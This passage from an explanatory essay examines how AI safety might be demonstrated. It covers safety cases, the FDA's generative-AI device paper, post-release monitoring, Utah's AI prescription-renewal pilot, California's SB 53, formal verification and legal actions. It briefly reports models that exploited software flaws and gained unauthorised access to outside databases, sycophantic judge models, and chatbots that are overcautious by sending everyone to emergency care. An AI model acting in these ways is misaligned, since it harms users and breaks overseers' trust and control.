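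*Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) proposes a similar document for AI in healthcare, especially chatbots used for mental health support. When companies seek approval for a new health product, they usually have to explain why it should work. The maker of a cuffless blood-pressure monitor, for example, might explain how the light signal it reads tracks blood flow. Regulators call this biological plausibility. Alignment plausibility would be the equivalent for an AI system, an argument that its values, training and oversight are together consistent with safe and beneficial results.

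The model for this view is human therapy, where professional codes, training and supervision give patients reasons to trust a therapist. Williams and colleagues illustrate it with TheraGPT, a fictional therapy chatbot whose developer must support three claims.

The first is that the developer has specified suitable values. Williams and colleagues think that general principles such as helpfulness are too vague for therapy. A clinical code for AI might require a chatbot to withhold reassurance that would encourage a patient to keep avoiding something, and to gently question a distorted belief instead of agreeing with it. Clinicians and people with experience of mental illness would help write the code.

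The developer must also show that training has instilled these values. Many developers use a second AI model to judge which replies best fit a written set of principles. If the judging model has learned to please users, its errors may pass into the chatbot. Williams and colleagues therefore want developers to measure how well the system follows its values at each stage of training.

The third claim is that someone will notice if the system goes wrong in use. A human supervisor follows a therapist's cases over time, and oversight of a chatbot would likewise have to follow users over weeks or months. This would reveal harms that the self-harm safety case left out. A user could become dependent on a chatbot, or develop increasingly strange beliefs, even if no single reply counted as a serious failure.

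Because of such harms, Williams and colleagues choose an argument based on trust. They reject an argument from inability because a chatbot that discusses suicide can say something dangerous. Filters that block individual messages cannot detect damage that builds up over many conversations.

Developers may soon need this kind of argument. Australia's medical regulator has said that general-purpose AI systems may count as medical devices when people use them for a medical purpose. Williams and colleagues read this as requiring developers either to prevent such use or to show that it is safe.

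But plausibility is weak evidence of benefit, since drugs with well-understood mechanisms still fail in trials. Williams and colleagues do ask for evidence, before and after release, that a system follows its stated values, but a chatbot could follow them and leave its users no better off. They also admit that the science of measuring alignment is far less mature than physiology, and hope that adopting the standard now would push developers to improve that science. For some years, then, regulators would review arguments with important steps that nobody could properly check. The developer would also choose most of the measures, the kind of freedom that worries critics of safety cases.

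### Nimrod and the danger of paper safety

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft already had a safety case, completed the year before. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that the plane was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

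Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) describes how the work went wrong and calls the result "paper safety". The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work to the aircraft's original manufacturers. Staff at the base that operated the Nimrods took no part, and very few of them knew that the safety case existed. It was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, with about 40% of the risks still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the plane.

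Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself encourages such failures. She makes this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and other papers, which Hawkins summarises. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and neglect evidence that it is not. This confirmation bias gets worse if they start writing the argument after the design is finished, because a serious problem would then be expensive to fix.

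Leveson would rather have the regulator prescribe the process. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), an email to a mailing list on system safety, Leveson argued that a company following required steps cannot choose what the regulator sees. A contributor who replied in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* had seen no systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety cases, and knew of companies that presented the same material under both prescriptive and safety-case systems, though this is one person's impression. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, concludes from the research that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who specialize in safety cases, reject the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a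 credible risk.

Leveson's remedy would suit the self-harm example. A regulator could write the test conversations and define what counts as a serious failure, so the company could not choose easy tests. For a frontier model, a regulator could prescribe tests for the dangers it knows about and ask the company for an argument about the rest. Buhl and colleagues allow for this mixture.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases and has called them "invaluable" when used properly. The review recommended making them shorter, giving operators and maintenance crews a major role, and renaming them "Risk Cases" so that their authors would stop assuming safety. The armed forces kept the method but did not adopt the new name. The MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, a British military manual on aircraft safety cases, has a chapter on their pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element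 4* (2026) still sets out what the ministry expects of safety cases.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the regulator or the armed services write the document, rather than the manufacturer. Most proposals for frontier AI instead have the developer write it, since few outsiders know enough about the model. That makes the reviewers more important, because the developer has money at stake.

### Recorded doubts, hostile reviewers and numbers

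Defenders of safety cases have tried to build criticism into the method. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks authors to search systematically for defeaters and record each one with its answer. A critic may also write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. Hawkins has authors look for reasons the new claims might be wrong each time they split a claim, so that they can still change the design.

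A company can easily list only the doubts it knows how to answer. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn that poor records allow companies to game audits and project false confidence. They propose a standard card for each doubt that records who raised it, why it matters, which version of the system it concerns, what the developer did about it and what risk remains. The card should also preserve the arguments that reviewers rejected. For the chatbot, a card could show an auditor that someone asked in March about long conversations and that the company dismissed the question without running a test. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two systems but have not yet studied whether the cards help auditors find more faults.

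A company's own staff may share its blind spots. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends outside "safety-case red-teamers" whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the reasoning. Bringing in outsiders does not guarantee that the reasoning gets scrutinized. Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process and ignore the substance. A useful critic of the chatbot company would need to read real conversations and run new tests, not just check that the table was complete.

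Barrett and colleagues also tried to quantify confidence, which is separate from the failure rate in the claim. For example, a company might be 95% confident that serious failures will stay below 1 in 1,000. They examined a small part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. This part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the conclusion would be only 70%.

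Assuming the five sub-claims about the chatbot are independent, 95% confidence in each gives 77% confidence in the top claim. Running more conversations could make the company surer of its test result, but not surer that the clinicians defined serious failure correctly. Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim might give better results. The company could also have more confidence in a weaker claim, such as a limit of 1 in 500.

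Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts and estimate the probability for each component, which makes the exercise easier to repeat than a meeting of human experts. But a panel can give the same wrong answer every time. Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers hard to produce, though they thought the attempt improved the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, argue that no single attribute can capture confidence. A precise total could also hide one very weak component, so a decision-maker needs to see the doubts as well as the number.

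None of these remedies has much of a track record. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective but that there is little empirical evidence either way. Such evidence is hard to collect because serious accidents are rare.

### Arguments and trials

A reviewed argument is most useful when a good test exists but does not quite match the planned use. For example, a hospital that wants to install the newer version of the MASAI software could argue that the trial's result still applies and explain how the new version's scores would change the radiologists' work. Reviewers could then examine each reason. Mukundan and colleagues make the related point that if a trial shows that AI-written summaries save doctors time, someone still has to establish that the summaries preserve the meaning of the medical record.

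An argument is a poor substitute for a test that someone could run. Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment by Bean and colleagues (2026) with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios. People who used language models identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who relied on their usual resources, and were not significantly better at choosing what to do. Yet the models performed well when researchers tested them alone, so it would have been reasonable to argue that their medical knowledge would help people recognise what was wrong with them. Some users left out important information, some models misunderstood what users told them, and users did not always follow good advice. A careful reviewer might have predicted all of these problems, but it took an experiment to show that together they outweighed the models' knowledge.

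## The view that some proof should come from use after release

Bean and colleagues found problems that testing the models alone would have missed, but they used only ten prepared scenarios. People with medical problems of their own will ask about far more. Some regulators, consultants and developers therefore want to gather part of the evidence from real use, and to restrict or withdraw a system if that evidence is unfavorable.

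Supporters of this view first argue that a chatbot can face too many situations to test them all before release. If its advice should depend on just 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether she is pregnant or takes blood thinners, there are more than a million possible combinations, and patients could word each one in different ways. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the FDA accepts that generative AI devices, which compose an answer to whatever the user types, may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test.

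Evidence from before release also goes out of date. The MASAI trial, for example, tested an older version of the screening software, and a chatbot can change faster than that software. Waiting for more evidence leaves patients without a product that might have helped them.

Some important facts about a system do not exist until people use it. For example, a patient who has had ten good answers from a chatbot may stop checking its answers. Testing the chatbot by itself cannot measure this change, and a short trial may end before it happens.

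These are good reasons to keep collecting evidence after release, but they do not settle the main dispute, which is whether a developer may supply less evidence beforehand.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA asked the public that question in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. The agency stressed that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The FDA also left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The law firm Covington noted in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be years away, since the main guidance on AI devices came years after the FDA's first discussion paper on them in 2019.

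The FDA would rate a product's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output. The least independent products give information, such as a heart disease risk score, without pointing to any action. Products at the second level direct the user to do something, those at the third act under a clinician's supervision, and those at the fourth act alone.

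A product can therefore be risky even if it only gives advice. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital, or telling a patient how to adjust their insulin, is high risk. Among products that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks as less risky than one that orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

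Companies could not easily move a product down the scale by adding a disclaimer. The FDA observed that an instruction followed by "talk to your doctor" is still an instruction. It would look at whole conversations, because a chatbot may begin with general information and end by telling the user what to do. It is also considering whether products for patients carry more risk than products for professionals, since patients are less able to spot a mistake. It would count excessive caution as a fault, so a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would score badly.

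### Examining a device like a doctor

Examiners test trainee doctors on a sample of knowledge and judgement, not on every patient they might meet. The trainees do their early work under the supervision of senior doctors and are reassessed later. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" assessment for AI devices.

The first stage is benchmarking, which means running large numbers of prepared tests without involving patients. The company would test the finished product, not just the underlying model. For a hypothetical chatbot that advises adults with diabetes on their insulin, safety tests would check that it recognises emergencies, stays on topic when users try to trick it, and acknowledges uncertainty. Tests of clinical skill would cover its medical knowledge, follow-up questions, dose calculations and clarity of explanation. Testers would also reword questions to see whether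 the answers changed, and compare results across dialects and levels of literacy. If the chatbot could take actions, such as ordering supplies, they would check that it stopped for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

The company would fix the scoring rules and pass marks in advance. Graders, including any language models used as graders, would have to be independent of the company and the model's developer. Benchmarking would then be a real demonstration, because the product could fail. But its value depends on the questions. The FDA recognises that a public benchmark's questions may have been in the model's training data, which would make a good score meaningless.

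The second stage, clinical confirmation, tests whether good scores carry over to practice. The FDA describes five methods, which the table applies to the insulin chatbot.

| Method | What the company would do | Could the chatbot affect a patient's care? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Give the chatbot questions and records from past patients and check its answers | No |
| Shadow deployment | Run it on live cases in a clinic, but record its answers and hide them from staff and patients | No |
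| Standardised patient interactions | Have trained actors play patients and consult it | No |
| Clinician adjudication | Have clinicians judge how it handled real cases, sometimes without knowing which answers came from AI | Depends on the design |
| Prospective study | Let patients use it and follow what happens to them, sometimes with a randomised comparison group | Yes |

The agency would not require a prospective study of every product. That seems sensible for low-risk products, but the first two methods show only what a chatbot would have told a patient, not what the patient would have done next. Testing with actors is closer to real use, but it can't show whether a patient who misunderstood a dose would go on to inject the wrong amount.

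The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the comparison with doctors. The Chamber, a business federation, would rather test each task a device is meant to perform than make broad claims about its competence. It is probably right about this. A doctor who can manage a complicated case of kidney failure can almost certainly convert milligrams to grams, but a language model may get the hard question right and the easy one wrong. We can therefore infer less about a model's untested abilities than about a doctor's.

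Companies that build on someone else's model may also know little about it. The FDA suggests a voluntary "master file", in which the model's developer would confidentially tell the agency about things such as training data, known failures and plans for updates. A device company could, with permission, refer to the file without seeing its contents. According to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the file would not clear the model for any medical use, and the device company would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. The FDA concedes that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A developer with a billion-dollar general business may not disclose it for a few medical customers.

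### Trading certainty before release for monitoring after it

The most important question in the discussion paper is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company monitors it closely once it is on sale. The agency describes three kinds of monitoring. A company could repeat the benchmark tests at intervals and compare the scores with the originals. Independent clinicians could review a sample of real conversations. Or the company could watch its data for signs of declining performance. Other AI systems might do some of this work, but someone would have to evaluate them too.

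In a hypothetical example, the FDA wants the insulin chatbot to give harmful advice in fewer than 4 in every 1,000 conversations. Before release, the company tests 2,000 conversations and finds four harmful answers. That is a rate of 2 in 1,000, but allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 in 1,000, so the result is inconclusive. A strict rule would keep the chatbot off the market. If the FDA instead accepts some of the proof after release, the chatbot goes on sale and clinicians review 1,000 real conversations a month. After six months they have found 12 harmful answers in 6,000 conversations. The likely range is now about 1 to 3.5 in 1,000, so the company has met the limit.

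The clinicians now have their answer, and patients have had a useful product six months sooner. But if the chatbot handled 100,000 conversations a month, it also gave harmful advice about 1,200 times during the monitoring. If the true rate had been 5 in 1,000, it would have done so 3,000 times.

Innolitics, a consulting firm that helps companies get medical software through FDA review, strongly favours letting some proof come from use after release. It argues that studies before release can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, and that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. The firm's clients would save money, which doesn't make the argument wrong, but the argument depends on companies monitoring their products properly once they have something to sell and less to gain from finding problems.

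Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that existing FDA guidance already lets data from after release fill some gaps in the evidence of effectiveness. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to act on that guidance. Lenz also thinks some of the proposed controls after release may need new legal powers. Without those powers, the FDA could approve products in return for monitoring that it cannot enforce.

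The proposal had drawn more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, by the time the comment period closed on October 19, 2026, according to RAPS, an association for people who work in regulation. The Chamber supported the two axes but said that companies and reviewers had no consistent way to place a product on them. It asked for worked examples and warned that if requirements jumped at each boundary, companies would design products to fall just on the easier side. It also opposed treating products as riskier simply because patients use them. Groups representing doctors and hospitals wanted developers to be responsible for how their devices perform, arguing that makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

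An earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices in real use gives some reason for caution about accepting lighter studies before release in exchange for monitoring afterward. MedTech Dive reported that patients asked for stronger reporting after release, while device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules. If companies won lighter studies before release and also kept monitoring light, the public would get less evidence.

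Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, rejects accepting less proof before release in exchange for proof from later use when the AI provides psychotherapy. It wants "randomized, well-powered studies" of every such device and wants these devices placed in the highest risk class by default.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA already has one way to regulate a product that keeps changing. In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result each change must achieve before release. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the product, the company can make those changes without applying again. The agency accepted the first such plans in 2020, according to Covington, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority.

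For example, the maker of software that reads mammograms might plan to retrain it twice a year on new images. The plan could require the company to test each new version on the same 5,000 stored mammograms, including 500 from women with cancer, and never to train on them. The company could release a new version only if it detects at least as many cancers as the version the FDA authorised, raises no more than 1% more false alarms, and performs no worse for any age group. If a version fails, clinics keep the old one. The plan would not cover a version that reads CT scans or one that lets clinics drop the second radiologist. Those changes alter what the product is for, so the company would need to go back to the FDA.

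The company still bears the burden of proof under this arrangement, and the FDA sets the standard before anyone knows the result. Innolitics compares this to programmers writing tests before they write the code, except that here the regulator approves the tests.

The plan depends on the company knowing what it is going to change, which is harder with generative AI. The company behind the insulin chatbot might rewrite its instructions to the model every week, and the firm that supplies the model might replace it with little warning. Hall Render notes that such changes are difficult to specify in advance. The FDA suggests rerunning the original benchmark after a change, which does not require anyone to predict the change. It has also asked how a device company should detect changes its supplier makes. A contract could require notice of updates, or let the company keep using an old version until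 it has tested the new one.

### California's approach to frontier models

California has gone further in relying on evidence from after release. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, lets frontier developers design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those safeguards, and makes public bodies responsible for checking the developers' claims.

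*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers. AI changes so quickly that rules written now may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence that lawmakers can use when writing later laws. Developers hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to manage the risks and show their reasons, and then verifies what they say.

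The Carnegie report argues that the need has grown since the law passed, because models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

SB 53 and the FDA's proposal differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. The FDA could still keep a device off the market, even if it became more tolerant of uncertainty. A frontier developer does not need California's approval to release a model, so weak evidence does not delay the release. A company that designs its own safeguards also largely decides which claims about them to test.

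That makes the scheme depend heavily on verification, which is its less developed half. The Carnegie report describes the law as a first step and says that California must build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, two of the companies with the most at stake in how California applies the law.

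### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah has tried a more gradual approach, a limited release in which doctors check less of the AI's work as it handles more patients. Around the start of 2026 the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Fortune (2026) reported that state officials hoped to cut costs and stop patients running out of medicine, especially in rural areas with few doctors. Doctors' groups warned that the program put patients at risk.

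A patient visits a website and proves who they are. The AI asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then either sends a renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. The system can only renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed.

The trial was due to last 12 months. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describes its three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review the AI's decisions afterwards. The third phase covers later patients. Doctronic must send the state a monthly report of the requests it received, the AI's decisions and the reviewing doctors' decisions. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from AI and refer any of them to a doctor.

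In May, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommendations to renew, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of them. A doctor could stop those renewals in the first phase, but in the second the patient might already have the medicine. Disagreement is an imperfect measure of dangerous mistakes, because two doctors may also disagree about a renewal, and a doctor who agrees with the AI may have missed the same thing it did. The sample was small, and the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent review, and the trial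 was still in its first phase when Fierce Healthcare reported the results.

The trial has also shown that its designers had not settled what health information the AI needs. The AI relies partly on what patients say about their own health, which may be incomplete. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the state should require access to patients' existing health records, and compared the information available to the AI with what doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. Such a gap is easier to fix after 250 patients than once the AI is in wide use.

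### The public as test subjects

Critics object that releasing a system to find out whether it is safe turns the public into test subjects. The people who got harmful advice from the insulin chatbot in its first six months were, in effect, in an experiment they had not agreed to join.

Medicine tests unproven treatments on people only under certain conditions, and supporters of staged release propose similar ones. The first is consent. Patients in Utah must be told that they are dealing with AI, a safeguard that the health law scholar Michelle Mello welcomes in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Proper consent would require more than this, since a patient might want to know that doctors had disagreed with 9% of the AI's recommendations, and would need another affordable way to get the medicine. Consent also does not protect people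 who never chose the system, such as someone whose benefit claim is screened by fraud software or a pedestrian in front of a driverless car.

Limiting the scale protects people whether or not they agreed. If a fault in Doctronic's system appears among the first 250 patients, it can reach only those 250. When a developer updates a popular chatbot for every user on the same day, those users have no such protection.

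Even with a limit on numbers, a trial needs a rule for when to stop. Suppose Utah had decided to pause its trial if doctors judged three or more of the first 250 renewals to be dangerous. If the AI's true rate of dangerous renewals were 1 in 50, the state would have about an 88% chance of pausing. If it were 1 in 200, the chance would be about 13%. A stricter rule would catch more bad systems but also stop more good ones. Officials should debate which odds are right before the trial starts, because afterwards the company has customers and staff to protect, and someone can argue that the third dangerous renewal was a special case.

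These conditions suit harms that are small enough to tolerate and visible enough to count. A wrong prescription renewal usually meets both tests, because a doctor can find it and a pharmacist can often correct it. An attack with a biological weapon would be too harmful to tolerate. The developer also has to be able to stop the system's use. It can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

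## The view that safety cannot be demonstrated in advance

Some researchers conclude that no test before release can show that a general-purpose AI system is safe. Nobody has a complete list of the mistakes to count for such a system, whereas Utah can count mistakes among its first 250 patients because doctors broadly know what a bad prescription renewal looks like. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) set out much of the argument in *AI safety is not a model property*. They think that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

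### The premises

The sceptical view has four premises. People can type anything into a general-purpose system, so testers cannot try every input. Nobody can fully specify safe behaviour. People who want to cause harm change their methods once they learn what the safeguards block. The same output can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. If these premises are true, tests before release cover a small and possibly unrepresentative part of how the system will be used, and graders may not recognise every failure they see.

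Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that whether a model's output is harmful depends on the setting in which it is used. An email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks a colleague to open an attachment is ordinary office correspondence, unless the attachment contains malware. A model asked to write the email has no access to the attachment, so the only way to make it refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. Biological weapons raise the same problem, because most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

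They allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. The essay's argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful.

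Later events have weakened one of their examples. In 2024 they cited their own finding that openly released models added little cybersecurity risk. Anthropic's Mythos has since found and exploited software weaknesses, and a model that cannot do this is safer than Mythos in almost any setting.

The premises do not all apply to narrow tools, as a comparison of three systems shows.

| Premise | Mammogram reader | Fraud software | General-purpose chatbot |
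|---|---|---|---|
| Testers cannot try every input | True, but they can sample real scans | True, but they can sample real applications | True, and future uses are hard to sample |
| Nobody can fully specify safe behaviour | Mostly false, since doctors later learn who had cancer | Partly true, since people disagree about what is fair | True |
| People adapt to the safeguards | Mostly false, since patients have no reason to trick it | True | True |
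| Harm depends on the setting | True, but the maker can specify the setting | True, but the agency controls the setting | True, and the developer cannot foresee most settings |

A narrow tool is easier to test largely because it can do so little. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a blog post, gives the example of a system that can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however capable the model inside it is. The acceptable error rate still depends on how the tool is used. A rate that is acceptable for identifying hot dogs would be too high for software that tells tumours from healthy tissue.

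### What a mathematical proof covers

The huge number of possible inputs is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Kleppmann (2025) explains the method in *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*. An engineer writes a formal specification, a precise statement of what a piece of code must do, and then proves mathematically that the code always meets it.

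Formal proofs about software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company's partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse).

The specifications came from fuzzing, in which engineers feed software random or mangled data to see whether it crashes. Each library already had small test programs for this, and according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers converted them into formal specifications automatically. Claude then had to prove that a test program would finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of possible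 inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs are limited to 239 of these test programs, running in a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and of RISC-V, a type of processor. Most laptops and phones use other processors, so they run different compiled code.

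For a library that unpacks compressed files, the proof means that no file under the size limit, however malicious, can crash the test program on the modelled machine. It doesn't cover parts of the library that the test program never uses, and it doesn't establish that the library unpacks files correctly. Proving correctness requires a separate specification. For the compression format zlib, engineers had already published a standard, and OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux version meets it. Neither kind of proof shows whether the unpacked file contains legitimate data or, for example, a stolen medical record.

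Faults can also lie in the software or hardware that proved code runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break another version of zlib, which its developers had verified with the proof-checking language Lean. The attempt exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program needed to run. *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* states that a proof guarantees reliability only if the specification is correct and the hardware meets its own specification.

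No one has a comparable specification for "does not harm its users". An engineer can define a crash exactly because it is a state of a computer, but whether a reply harms someone depends on more than the words on the screen. Suppose two people with diabetes send the insulin chatbot the same message, with the same blood sugar reading, and it recommends the same dose to both. One collapses after taking it because she had injected insulin an hour earlier and forgot to mention it, while the other is fine. Any specification that refers only to inputs and outputs must permit both replies or forbid both, so it will be wrong about one of them, and faster ways of writing proofs will not help. The developer could make the chatbot ask about recent injections, but the user might misremember.

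A developer could still prove a narrower claim, such as that the chatbot never recommends more than ten units of insulin at once. Someone would then have to argue that this limit keeps patients safe, using the proof as one piece of evidence.

### The hope of guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to produce proofs that cover an AI system's effects on the outside world, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. They would start with a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification would define which effects are acceptable. Finally, a verifier would produce a proof that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or that its chance of failing is below some limit.

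An automatic insulin pump suits this approach well. Physiologists have equations for how insulin and food change blood sugar, and the specification could require the pump to keep blood sugar above a dangerously low level. The verifier would have to show that the pump does this for every patient the equations describe.

Engineers could also use proof to contain an AI system they don't fully understand. They could put a small controller between the AI and an insulin pump and prove that the controller never lets the pump deliver more than a set amount per hour, whatever the AI requests. The proof would need to cover only the controller, which might be a few hundred lines of code. Chip designers already do something similar when they prove small parts of a design correct and test the whole with random inputs.

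Claude's proofs make these hopes more realistic, because the cost of expert labour had been one of the main obstacles. They help much less with the world model. A patient with kidney disease may respond to insulin in a way the equations leave out. For a chatbot, the model would have to describe how people react to advice, flattery and bad news, and nobody has such a model. Even the pump's controller prevents only one kind of failure and doesn't protect patients from too little insulin, which is also dangerous.

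### Withholding release or accepting the risk

If nobody can show that a system is safe, one response is to keep it off the market. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in a California court to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their evidence includes the companies' own warnings that AI could someday destroy humanity. According to Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026), the freeze would last until the companies can address the dangers.

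Opponents of a duty to prove safety agree that nobody knows what a proof of safety for a frontier model would look like, and they argue that a law requiring one would therefore in effect ban such models. They think loose enforcement would be little better. A developer might have to submit thousands of pages that only a company with a large compliance department could produce. Or it might prove something narrow, such as that its model never uses a racial slur, which would have little to do with the dangers that prompted the law.

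Critics are right that safety cannot be literally proven in advance, but supporters of a duty to demonstrate it usually mean strong evidence, like the "reasonable assurance" that US medical device law requires. This answers the objection for AI that reads mammograms, but it is a weaker answer for frontier models. Wasil and colleagues, who favour the duty, admitted in 2024 that some of the evidence they wanted did not yet exist. A strict regulator might therefore turn down frontier models for years, which the groups suing in San Francisco would welcome.

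A system is not dangerous merely because nobody has demonstrated that it is safe. A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* argues that a metal rod makes a car exactly as safe whether or not a safety standard for the rod exists, but would still think it foolish to use the rod without one. The decision to go ahead with an AI system has to depend on how bad a failure could be, who would suffer from it and what people would lose by waiting, and the impossibility argument does not settle any of these questions.

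Those who would go ahead with deployment often want the law to deal with harm after it occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse outside the model, such as in email scanners. They would also require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, because an account with hundreds of past requests is easier to judge than a single request as it arrives. But they doubt that the law can make developers pay their share of the costs: "legally speaking, we have no tool to enforce that". Two government actions in 2026 are testing whether existing consumer protection and nuisance law can partly provide such a tool.

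### The FTC and evidence for safety claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law. Since the 1970s, its policy has been that a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual advertising claim before making it. How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors such as the type of product, the cost of testing and the harm a false claim would do. For health and safety claims, the FTC generally expects competent and reliable scientific evidence.

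A company that advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers and only later pays for a study has broken the rule even if the study supports the claim, because it had no basis for the claim when it made it. The rule resembles approval before release, but it applies to the company's claims rather than to the product. A company that makes no safety claims therefore needs no evidence under the rule, and a vague slogan about caring for users probably requires none either.

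The FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) says that on October 14 the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that on October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. With both internal records and marketing materials, FTC staff could compare what a company told customers with what it knew at the time. Demands of this kind come before any lawsuit, and it is unclear whether the staff will apply the substantiation rule.

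### California's suit against OpenAI

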